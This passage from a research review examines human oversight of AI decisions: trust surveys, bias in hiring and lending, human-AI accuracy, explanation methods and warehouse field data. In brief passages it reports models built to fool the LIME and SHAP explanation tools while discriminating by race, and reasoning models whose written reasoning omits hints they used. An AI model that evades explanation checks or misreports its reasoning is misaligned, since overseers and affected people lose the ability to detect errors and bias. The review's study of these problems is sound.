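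Horvath and colleagues presented accuracy and human involvement as facts about each system. In the Belgian experiments, the assurances came from the federal government, so participants also had to decide whether to believe them. People who distrust the government most need persuading, but they have little reason to believe its account of its own safeguards, so a promised check is least persuasive to them.

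The promise may also have addressed the wrong concern. The text on human involvement said that civil servants would prevent mistakes, but the description everyone read had raised questions about privacy. Having a trained official check the results does not stop the data from being collected, so it will not reassure a person who objects to the government tracking her phone at a festival.

Appeals may matter more than a promised reviewer because they give the applicant something to do. She can start the process herself, point to the misread payslip and find out whether anyone listens, whereas with a reviewer she has to hope that a stranger is paying attention. The British experiment did not test this explanation. Its participants knew only whether an appeal was possible, not who would hear it, how long it would take or how often appeals succeeded.

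### What a hypothetical scenario leaves out

Participants in these experiments could not lose a benefit, a job or a parking space, so they were not vulnerable in the way that trust requires. A claimant waiting for rent money might care much more about having a person check the decision than the experiments suggest, or might care only about how soon the money arrives.

Horvath and colleagues point out that their tables gave participants complete information about each system, whereas real applicants may have no access to it and may not look for it. Accuracy may have had a large effect on participants' choices partly because they saw it as a plain number, which benefits offices don't include in their letters. Applicants who can't see how accurate a system is may judge it by things they can see, such as a signature or a polite reply.

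The human in a scenario always performs as described. In the Belgian text, civil servants evaluate every outcome thoroughly, and the text doesn't mention time limits such as four minutes per file. The British table listed the algorithm's accuracy separately from the human share. Participants could not know whether the administrator would correct the algorithm's errors or add new ones, so those who chose the system with more human involvement may have been choosing more mistakes.

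Attitudes to AI have also changed since the British study, which predates ChatGPT by almost three years. And a single questionnaire cannot show what happens after a mistake. A customer might hardly notice a company's promise of human support until her parcel disappears. Her trust in the company will then rise or fall depending on whether she can reach someone and what that person can do.

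## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

In the survey experiments, people answered questions about imaginary reviewers. Other researchers have given people real recommendations from AI systems, some of them wrong or unfair, and recorded how people responded.

### Hiring and lending on biased advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human overseers would prevent an AI system from discriminating. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

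The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so they asked 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, which stood in for doing a job, people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, which stood in for repaying a bank, each person received a loan worth about €4, saw it triple in value, and chose how much to repay.

The team then trained AI systems on the results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85%. The researchers had no separate set of test cases, so both figures may be too high.

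Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair system and a third had advice from a generic one. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums, and lenders earned more if the applicant had repaid more. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and told those with a generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

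Despite that warning, they followed its advice as readily as the others followed the fair system's. Neither group followed the advice very closely. Even when the system's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, but people with AI advice earned no more than people without it.

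Even so, the advice changed which candidates were chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they favoured men. The generic system also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. An auditor who saw a recruiter reject nearly half of the system's recommendations might think she was judging independently, even though the system was still biasing her decisions against women.

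The professionals were also biased themselves. Before choosing, they had stated which types of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair system, a generic one or none, so a system that ignores nationality doesn't stop the person using it from taking nationality into account.

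*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, attributes the low use of the advice to algorithm aversion. Participants may also have made little use of it because they received no feedback during the task, so they could not discover that the system was usually right, and because many doubted that software could grade an interview. They were also playing for only about €4 to €6, and adding up numbers is not much like most jobs. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a bank's staff would follow its real software.

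"Fair" here also means only that the systems did not use gender or nationality. The researchers removed this information after trying to correct for both biases together without satisfactory results. Experts who later discussed the study asked whether removing it guarantees fairness. It doesn't, because a system that uses income can still disadvantage women if women earn less.

### Company interests and missing guidance

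Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals about how they made such decisions at work. When faced with a discriminatory recommendation, several thought first about what their employer would want. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said it would depend on company policy. The researchers report that the interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

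An overseer with this attitude may fully understand a recommendation and still see nothing to correct. A caseworker who believes her office wants to pay out less might regard an overly strict draft as a good one. Training her to find errors would not help much until the office made clear that a wrongful refusal counts as an error.

Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. One described a rule that let staff depart from a recommendation if they had a good reason, such as having spoken to the customer. This is useful because a conversation can reveal something the software has no record of.

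A weaker reason interviewees gave for overriding the system was that people are better at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that the opposite may be true. Their systems could take such combinations into account, but the simplified explanations on the screen made it look as if they only added up separate points. Some recruiters may therefore have overridden the system because of a limitation it didn't have.

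Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these views are, but the views suggest why a warning about discrimination might have little effect on people who think fairness is their employer's responsibility.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Overseers may also accept a system's mistakes about some people more readily than about others. Researchers call this *selective adherence*, meaning that people follow advice when it fits their stereotypes. It differs from automation bias, which would lead an overseer to accept wrong outputs about anyone.

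Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 100 claimants, 50 from an ethnic minority and 50 from the majority, and a caseworker accepts 60 of the flags. If the cause is automation bias, she might accept about 30 from each group. If it is selective adherence, she might accept 45 against the minority and 15 against the majority. The total is 60 in both cases, so her office could tell them apart only by comparing the groups.

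In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both tendencies in the Netherlands. Their participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and told others that a human expert had. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

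A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the scandal over the Dutch tax authority's childcare benefit algorithm. This time they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible. But nobody had tested these officials before the scandal, so they may never have behaved like the earlier participants. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments comes from the public, and we don't know whether the same officials would show the same results later.

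In both the Dutch and the Joint Research Centre experiments, people's prejudices influenced their decisions, and AI played no particular role in this. Replacing the software with a human adviser would not have removed the problem. An agency could check both the software's recommendations and its staff's overrides for bias.

### When a person and an AI system do better together

To find out whether a human check improves accuracy, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that did this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

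On average, people and AI working together performed worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a small difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the average.) They performed better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

The relevant comparison depends on the decision an office has to make. If its caseworkers currently work without software, the second comparison suggests that giving them software would help. If the office already has software and wants to know whether caseworker review makes decisions more accurate, the relevant comparison is between the reviewed decisions and the software's own.

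The result also depended strongly on whether people or the system were better at the task. When people were more accurate, the combination beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the system was more accurate, adding a person reduced performance by an average of 0.54 standard deviations compared with the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, both of which the AI performed with equal accuracy.

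| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 1,000 hotel reviews, the system alone would make 270 mistakes, and people using it would make 310. Participants were barely better than chance at spotting fakes, so they probably had little idea which of the system's answers to reject. In the bird task, participants knew enough to correct many of the system's mistakes and to accept its help elsewhere, which reduced errors from 270 to 100. The signal-detection model predicts the same pattern.

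The experiments behind these averages differ greatly. The averages also cover only what the researchers measured, which was usually accuracy or something similar. A person who slightly lowers accuracy might still be worth having if she treats claimants more fairly or listens to them. An office also needs to know in advance whether its staff or its software is better at a task, and it may never have tested this.

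The type of work seemed to matter too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing. When people created something, such as a text or an image, results improved on average, though the gain could have been due to chance. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the system in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few for a firm conclusion.

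The systems in this analysis are old by current standards. If its pattern still holds, better AI will make human checks harder to justify on accuracy alone, because software will outperform people at more tasks. But newer systems do not automatically help the people who use them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and let some of them consult chatbots, including one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted them did so in less than 35%, no better than people without them. The participants were seeking advice rather than checking decisions, so the study shows that people can miss much of the benefit of a good system, but not how well a trained overseer would do.

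People and AI may perform poorly together partly because participants seldom learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 study. Results were somewhat better in experiments where participants learned how their decisions had turned out, although the evidence was tentative. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they did not. The experiments also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause.

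Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's workshops also wanted to compare past recommendations with what happened afterwards. A bank can do this for the loans it grants, because it sees who repays, but it does not learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A benefits office has a similar problem, because if a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, the office sees no sign of the mistake.

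### How a little control changes use

Feedback can also put people off a good system. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Some participants first saw how a statistical model performed. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

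Participants who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform a person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment never saw their system's mistakes. The term "algorithm aversion" may therefore cover two different problems. People who have never seen a system's record need to see it, but those who have seen it fail may need to compare its failures with their own.

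In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues tested a way to reduce people's reluctance to use algorithms. Participants chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect model's. They were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by very little, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Participants who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

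Participants who could adjust the model made better forecasts because they used it more often, and it was more accurate than they were. This is a benefit where a model outperforms people, but it does not mean that the participants were good at finding the model's mistakes.

For example, staffing software might predict that a warehouse needs 60 people on a day when it will need 80. A shift manager who may change the figure by at most two can raise it only to 62, which leaves the warehouse 18 people short. She may still feel that she had a say in the decision, and may accept the software's next forecast more willingly. Her employer would then have led her to use the software more, and perhaps to trust it more, without having a check that can stop a serious mistake.

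Any organisation that wants its staff to accept a new system may therefore be tempted to let them make small adjustments and call this human oversight, since the option costs little and is popular. The organisation could test whether this is real oversight by feeding in some badly wrong forecasts and seeing whether managers can and do correct them.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

People may be too ready to accept advice they see first, so one remedy is to have them commit to an answer beforehand. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two related ones, in which participants had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when they were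 simply shown the advice and an explanation.

The designs did not eliminate the problem, and participants who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. People also disliked the designs that worked best, so an office that chose its screens by asking staff which they preferred might pick the wrong one. Deciding first protects the overseer's judgement from the software's influence, but not from her own prejudices.

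Seeing a system fail can also make people check it more. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant using software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly. A benefits office could similarly train caseworkers on real files in which the software misread a payslip. But such training covers only errors the office already knows about, and a software update may introduce others.

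Training people about automation bias had a more limited effect in simulated flight experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the training reduced how often people followed a wrong instruction, but not how often they missed a problem because the automation failed to raise an alarm. A caseworker with the same training might question a suspicious flag but still overlook an entitlement that the software never mentioned.

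The same experiment compared people working alone with people working in pairs. The pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems. Adding a second reviewer therefore may not add an independent check, although the pairs in this experiment worked together and did not reach separate verdicts.

Clear responsibility worked better, provided that people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people who expected to answer for either one made fewer errors of both kinds. Participants in the oversight workshops that Faas and colleagues ran also asked for a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities. Many offices instead make caseworkers answerable for speed by measuring how many files they close.

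All these experiments were short, and the ones on training and responsibility involved much older automation. None of them shows whether a caseworker would still check carefully after a year of drafts that are nearly always right.

### Checking AI outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, a participant receives one finished recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Real overseers often have more influence over the system and more work to do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in summer 2025 about how they supervise agents, AI systems that plan and write code largely on their own.

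Much of this supervision took place before an agent wrote anything. Developers gave the agent standing instructions, and one kept a list of things it must never delete. They worked out a plan with the agent and broke large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. This left them fewer mistakes to find later, an effect that an experiment on finished recommendations cannot detect.

Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a job taking unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track and that it was easier to stop it and start again, so intervening mostly meant discarding the agent's work.

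Afterwards, some developers read every line, especially if the code would become part of a larger system. One said colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others skimmed the code, checked that the agent's plan looked sensible, or accepted the work if it passed its tests. When developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

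Even reading every line did not guarantee an informed check. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the code "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers were similar. This comparison helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

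Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. They did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so watching the agents was less important. Longer tasks leave more time for an early mistake to spread before anyone reviews the result.

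Developers also have an advantage over caseworkers because they can run a program to see whether it works. A benefits office could gain part of this advantage by automatically comparing the income its software read from a payslip with the employer's tax records. Any mismatch would go to a caseworker, who would no longer need to read every file to find these errors. But several developers pointed out that checking test results instead of code is only as reliable as the tests, and the office's comparison would also miss any mistake nobody had thought to test for.

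## Experiments on explanations

If the caseworker could see how the software produced its draft, she might notice errors she would miss if she only compared the draft with tax records. Sterz and colleagues suggest explanations as one way to give overseers the knowledge they need.

Organisations also explain decisions to the people affected, either to show them that the process was fair or to let them contest a mistake. An explanation that works for one purpose may be useless for another. A considerate letter can leave a claimant feeling respected without telling her which income figure the office used. A screen that helps a caseworker trace a wrong figure might make no sense to the claimant.

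### Scores for each reason

Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model works overall, from local ones, which explain a single output. Their review of 48 articles found that developers mostly want to know how a model works internally, while users want to know about its results.

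Feature attribution is a common kind of local explanation. It divides a model's prediction, such as a 34% risk that a parcel will be delayed, among the facts that the model used.

| Part of the prediction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a parcel in ordinary conditions) | 10 |
| Bad weather | +12 |
| Port congestion | +9 |
| Carrier | +3 |
| Predicted risk of delay | 34 |

To produce these scores, the software runs the model many times, each time replacing some of the facts with ordinary values. Suppose the carrier always adds 3 points. Bad weather alone adds 8 and congestion alone adds 5, but together they add 21, because ships delayed by a storm then have to queue. Weather therefore adds 8 points if the software counts it before congestion, and 16 if it counts it afterwards. SHAP, a popular method, averages over the possible orders, which gives weather 12 points and congestion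 9.

A dispatcher could easily misread the result, because if the storm passed but the port stayed congested, the model's prediction would fall by 16 points, not 12. *Towards explainable decision support using hybrid neural models for logistic terminal automation* (D'Elia, Termine and Flammini, 2025) warns that such scores can mislead when factors interact or tend to occur together, and that they may not reflect real causes. For example, the carrier might add 3 points only because it serves remote addresses, in which case switching to another carrier would lower the predicted risk without getting the parcel there any sooner.

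Most importantly, the scores don't show whether the reasons are good ones. If the weather data came from the wrong city, the table would still show 12 points for bad weather, which would correctly describe what the model did. Someone who knows the subject can sometimes spot a bad reason. For example, if an explanation highlighted the snow, they would quickly see that the classifier was using it to tell wolves from huskies. But "bad weather" sounds like a sensible reason for a delay, so a dispatcher who hasn't checked the forecast has no cause to question it.

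A supplier could also deliberately hide a bad reason. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but produced harmless-looking explanations. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model on artificially altered cases, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers' models detected these cases and treated them fairly, but used race to decide the real ones.

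### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, a letter might tell a claimant that she would have qualified with an income below €1,600.

Suppose software refuses a permit for a house extension. With the extension, buildings would cover 46% of the plot, and the new wall would stand one metre from the boundary. To explain the refusal, the software varies these figures until the result changes. The application would have passed at 40% coverage, or at 43% if the wall stood half a metre further back. Someone has to choose which of these to put in the letter, and the smallest change in the figures may not be the cheapest to build. Other changes, such as a larger plot, might lead to approval but be no use to the applicant.

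If the applicant's drawings show only 38% coverage, she can tell that the software has misread them, perhaps by including a shed she plans to demolish. If 46% is correct, she can design a smaller extension.

But she may not need a smaller extension. The letter does not show where the 40% limit comes from. It could be in the local building code, or the software could have learned it from past refusals by a reviewer who disliked large extensions. If it came from the reviewer, she has good grounds for an appeal, but the letter encourages her to redesign her house instead. She would need to know the limit's source to contest it.

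Some systems explain a decision by showing similar past cases. The applicant would see other large extensions the city had refused, which might make this refusal look consistent even if the earlier refusals were wrong too.

### Models built to be readable

SHAP and LIME explain a model after developers have trained it. Developers can instead build a model simple enough for people to follow, such as a short decision tree, but it may miss patterns that a more complex model would find.

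D'Elia and colleagues propose a way to combine the two at freight terminals, where ships, trains and lorries meet. Their software would first turn raw data into quantities that terminal staff already use, such as yard congestion or crane idle time. It would then work out which of these quantities affect the others and learn equations for how they change over time.

In their example, a model forecasts that trains will keep running late at peak hours, when lorry traffic is also heavy. An ordinary feature-attribution score might show only that lorry traffic raised the forecast. With the proposed model, planners could ask what would happen if they added cranes or sent the lorries down another road. They could also see that the model advised rerouting the lorries because it predicted a bottleneck on the access road, not because the gates lacked capacity, as they had first assumed. A planner who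 knew that roadworks there would finish the next day would have a specific reason to reject the advice.

D'Elia and colleagues describe a plan that they did not test on terminal staff. Sensor data has gaps, and causes can be circular, as when a crowded yard slows the cranes, which makes the yard more crowded. *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025), which sets out the same approach, acknowledges that models based on such readable quantities are still underdeveloped for things that change over time. A diagram that shows a wrong cause will also look just as clear as a correct one.

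Readable models can also make mistakes harder to catch. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. People who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting the model's answers. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

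### When explanations increase agreement

In many early experiments, explanations seemed to help people make better decisions. But in most of these experiments the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have improved their results.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed that advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, which was either a set of highlighted words or phrases that had influenced the AI's judgment of a review, or a short written argument for its answer to a logic question.

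The AI's help made people more accurate on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the basic explanation 88%.

This small difference is the net result of two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an AI system gets 840 of 1,000 answers right, and explanations lead people to accept 1% more of its right answers and 5% more of its wrong ones. They gain about eight correct decisions and lose eight others. Overall accuracy barely changes, but the overseer catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is the reason for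 having her there.

Book reviews were an exception, where the basic explanation made people about 5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because they found out after each review whether they had been right. Caseworkers rarely get feedback that quickly.

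The researchers also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, but they did not become significantly more accurate overall.

Later experiments have produced broadly similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had AI advice alone by only 0.09.

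Even that may be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger benefits. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain from explanations was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Feature attribution did slightly better than counterfactuals and similar cases, but the differences could also be due to chance. An office is therefore unlikely to solve the problem just by switching to another kind of explanation.

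### When checking becomes cheaper

Explanations can reduce how often people accept an AI's wrong answers if they make checking much easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it.

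Researchers asked 731 people to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced this overreliance. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether the highlighted route crosses a wall is much quicker.

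The format of the explanation also mattered. Participants who saw the same route in words ("left, up, right") accepted wrong answers as often as people who had no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though that is a small group. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

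These results fit those of Bansal and colleagues. Participants in that study took only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighting a few words could not save them much effort. A caseworker with four minutes for a long file is more like someone facing a large maze. If the screen showed the income figure beside the line of the payslip it came from, she could check it in seconds, whereas a score showing that income added 30 points to the risk of refusal would not help her check anything.

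However, anyone could see when a route through the maze was wrong, because it crossed a wall. Many decisions cannot be checked this way. When a model predicts that a parcel has a 34% risk of delay, nothing on the screen can prove it wrong, and even an on-time delivery would not show whether the estimate was right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of the researchers on the earlier review experiments, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. By that standard, explanations are more promising for checking payslips and building plans than for predicting fraud.

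Even there, a highlighted payslip will not help the caseworker notice a disability allowance that the software never considered.

### Explanations in prose

Language models can now explain their answers in fluent sentences. A caseworker may find these explanations easier to read than a table of scores, but they are more like the written maze directions than the highlighted route, because she still has to check each sentence against the file.

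In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such explanations with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An office could therefore ask for drafts that link every claim to a page in the file, although caseworkers would need to open the links to benefit from them.

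Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

A model's prose may also leave out the real reason for its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

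Newer models' explanations may be more or less accurate, but the result shows why an office should not treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer. A draft might give a missing bank statement as the reason for refusing a claim when the claimant's address decided the outcome. The caseworker could confirm that the statement was missing and approve the draft, with no way of knowing that the software had not refused other claimants for the same omission.

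### Explanations and trust

The results are more positive on whether explanations make people trust a system more than on whether they improve decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found that people tended to place more trust in systems that were more explainable. The correlation was about 0.2, which would account for only about 4% of the differences in trust.

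Individual experiments can show much larger effects. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with help from two AI systems, one better than the other. Their average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 when they could question the system interactively. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust better reflected the quality of each system. At a bank, the staff who most need help judging the software may therefore also be the most easily reassured by an explanation.

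### What explanations do for the people affected

Members of the public usually see an explanation only after the decision. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested two ways of being open about an algorithm that officials use. Accessibility lets outsiders examine the algorithm, and explainability gives people understandable reasons for its result. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud, a case in which officials have more discretion.

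Giving reasons increased trust more than giving access to the code did. This is understandable, since few visa applicants could learn much from a program's code. However, a journalist or campaign group might use that access to find a fault that affects thousands of applicants, and an experiment on individual readers can't measure that benefit. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, which lists a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues with mixed results. Explanations again increased trust, but this time access mattered as well.

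The content of an explanation may matter little. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which Dutch participants saw a mock version of a system that the police use to advise the public. In the first, with 717 people, the explanation covered the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Every version increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. After the second experiment, with 1,005 people, the researchers suggested that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

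A small experiment with a nutrition app supports this idea. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some of their 30 participants explanations that contained no real information. These seemed to produce about as much trust as genuine explanations.

People may have good reason to value the effort an office makes to explain its decisions. An office that makes this effort may also decide more carefully, and claimants are entitled to courtesy even when their claims are refused. But an office can add a considerate explanation to every letter with almost no effort, including letters that contain mistakes. If the police system gave someone bad advice, an explanation would make that person more likely to follow it.

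In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about imaginary loan decisions, varying whether there was an explanation, a human overseer or a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. In the Belgian experiments, the promise of a check by civil servants had likewise done little to increase trust.

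These experiments measured what people thought of a decision, but not whether they could find a mistake in it. A claimant whose letter says that the office "carefully considered your income and household" may feel fairly treated, but unless the letter gives the income figure, she cannot tell that the software misread her payslip. An office could test whether its letters help people contest mistakes by giving volunteers a payslip and a refusal letter based on a misread figure, then counting how many notice the error.

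## Field data on workers who follow or override AI systems

In most of the experiments described so far, participants spent a short time on decisions that affected nobody. Packers, couriers and officials make real decisions all day, and their employers' records can show how often they depart from the software's recommendations, but seldom why. Some companies and agencies have therefore run field experiments, changing something for a random selection of orders or employees and leaving the rest unchanged.

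### Packers who take a bigger box

In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where packers receive software instructions on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box than recommended. Switching boxes took extra time and used more material.

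The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an *information deviation*, the worker uses information the software lacks to find a better solution. For example, the software treats a pillow as a rigid block and specifies a large box, but the packer squashes the pillow into a medium one. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. For example, the software finds the one arrangement of nine items that fits a small box, but the packer gives up after two attempts and fetches a medium one.

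A warehouse can learn from information deviations, for example by recording which products are soft, and would lose money by forbidding them. Packers who make complexity deviations need a simpler instruction, because forbidding the deviations would not make the small box easier to fill. The same distinction applies in a benefits office. A caseworker who overturns a refusal because the claimant has just phoned with new facts is correcting the software, while one who does so because every refusal requires a six-page form is avoiding work.

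Van Mieghem and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. For two weeks in August and September 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. On the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*.

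The new algorithm removed only about a fifth of the switching, and packers still switched boxes on nearly one in four targeted packages. The drop isn't evidence that they trusted the new algorithm more, since its instructions may have been closer to what they would have done anyway.

Adapting software to its users is safe only if their habits are harmless. For example, a benefits office could make overrides rarer by training its software to predict which refusals caseworkers tend to overturn, and to draft approvals in those cases. But if the caseworkers favoured applicants of their own nationality, as the recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did, the software would start to favour those applicants too.

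### Advice that workers ignore

Workers may ignore advice even when following it could benefit them. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) ran an experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week an algorithm chose the products for each machine, then used that week's sales to improve its next choice. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), the algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers who stocked the machines did not follow it.

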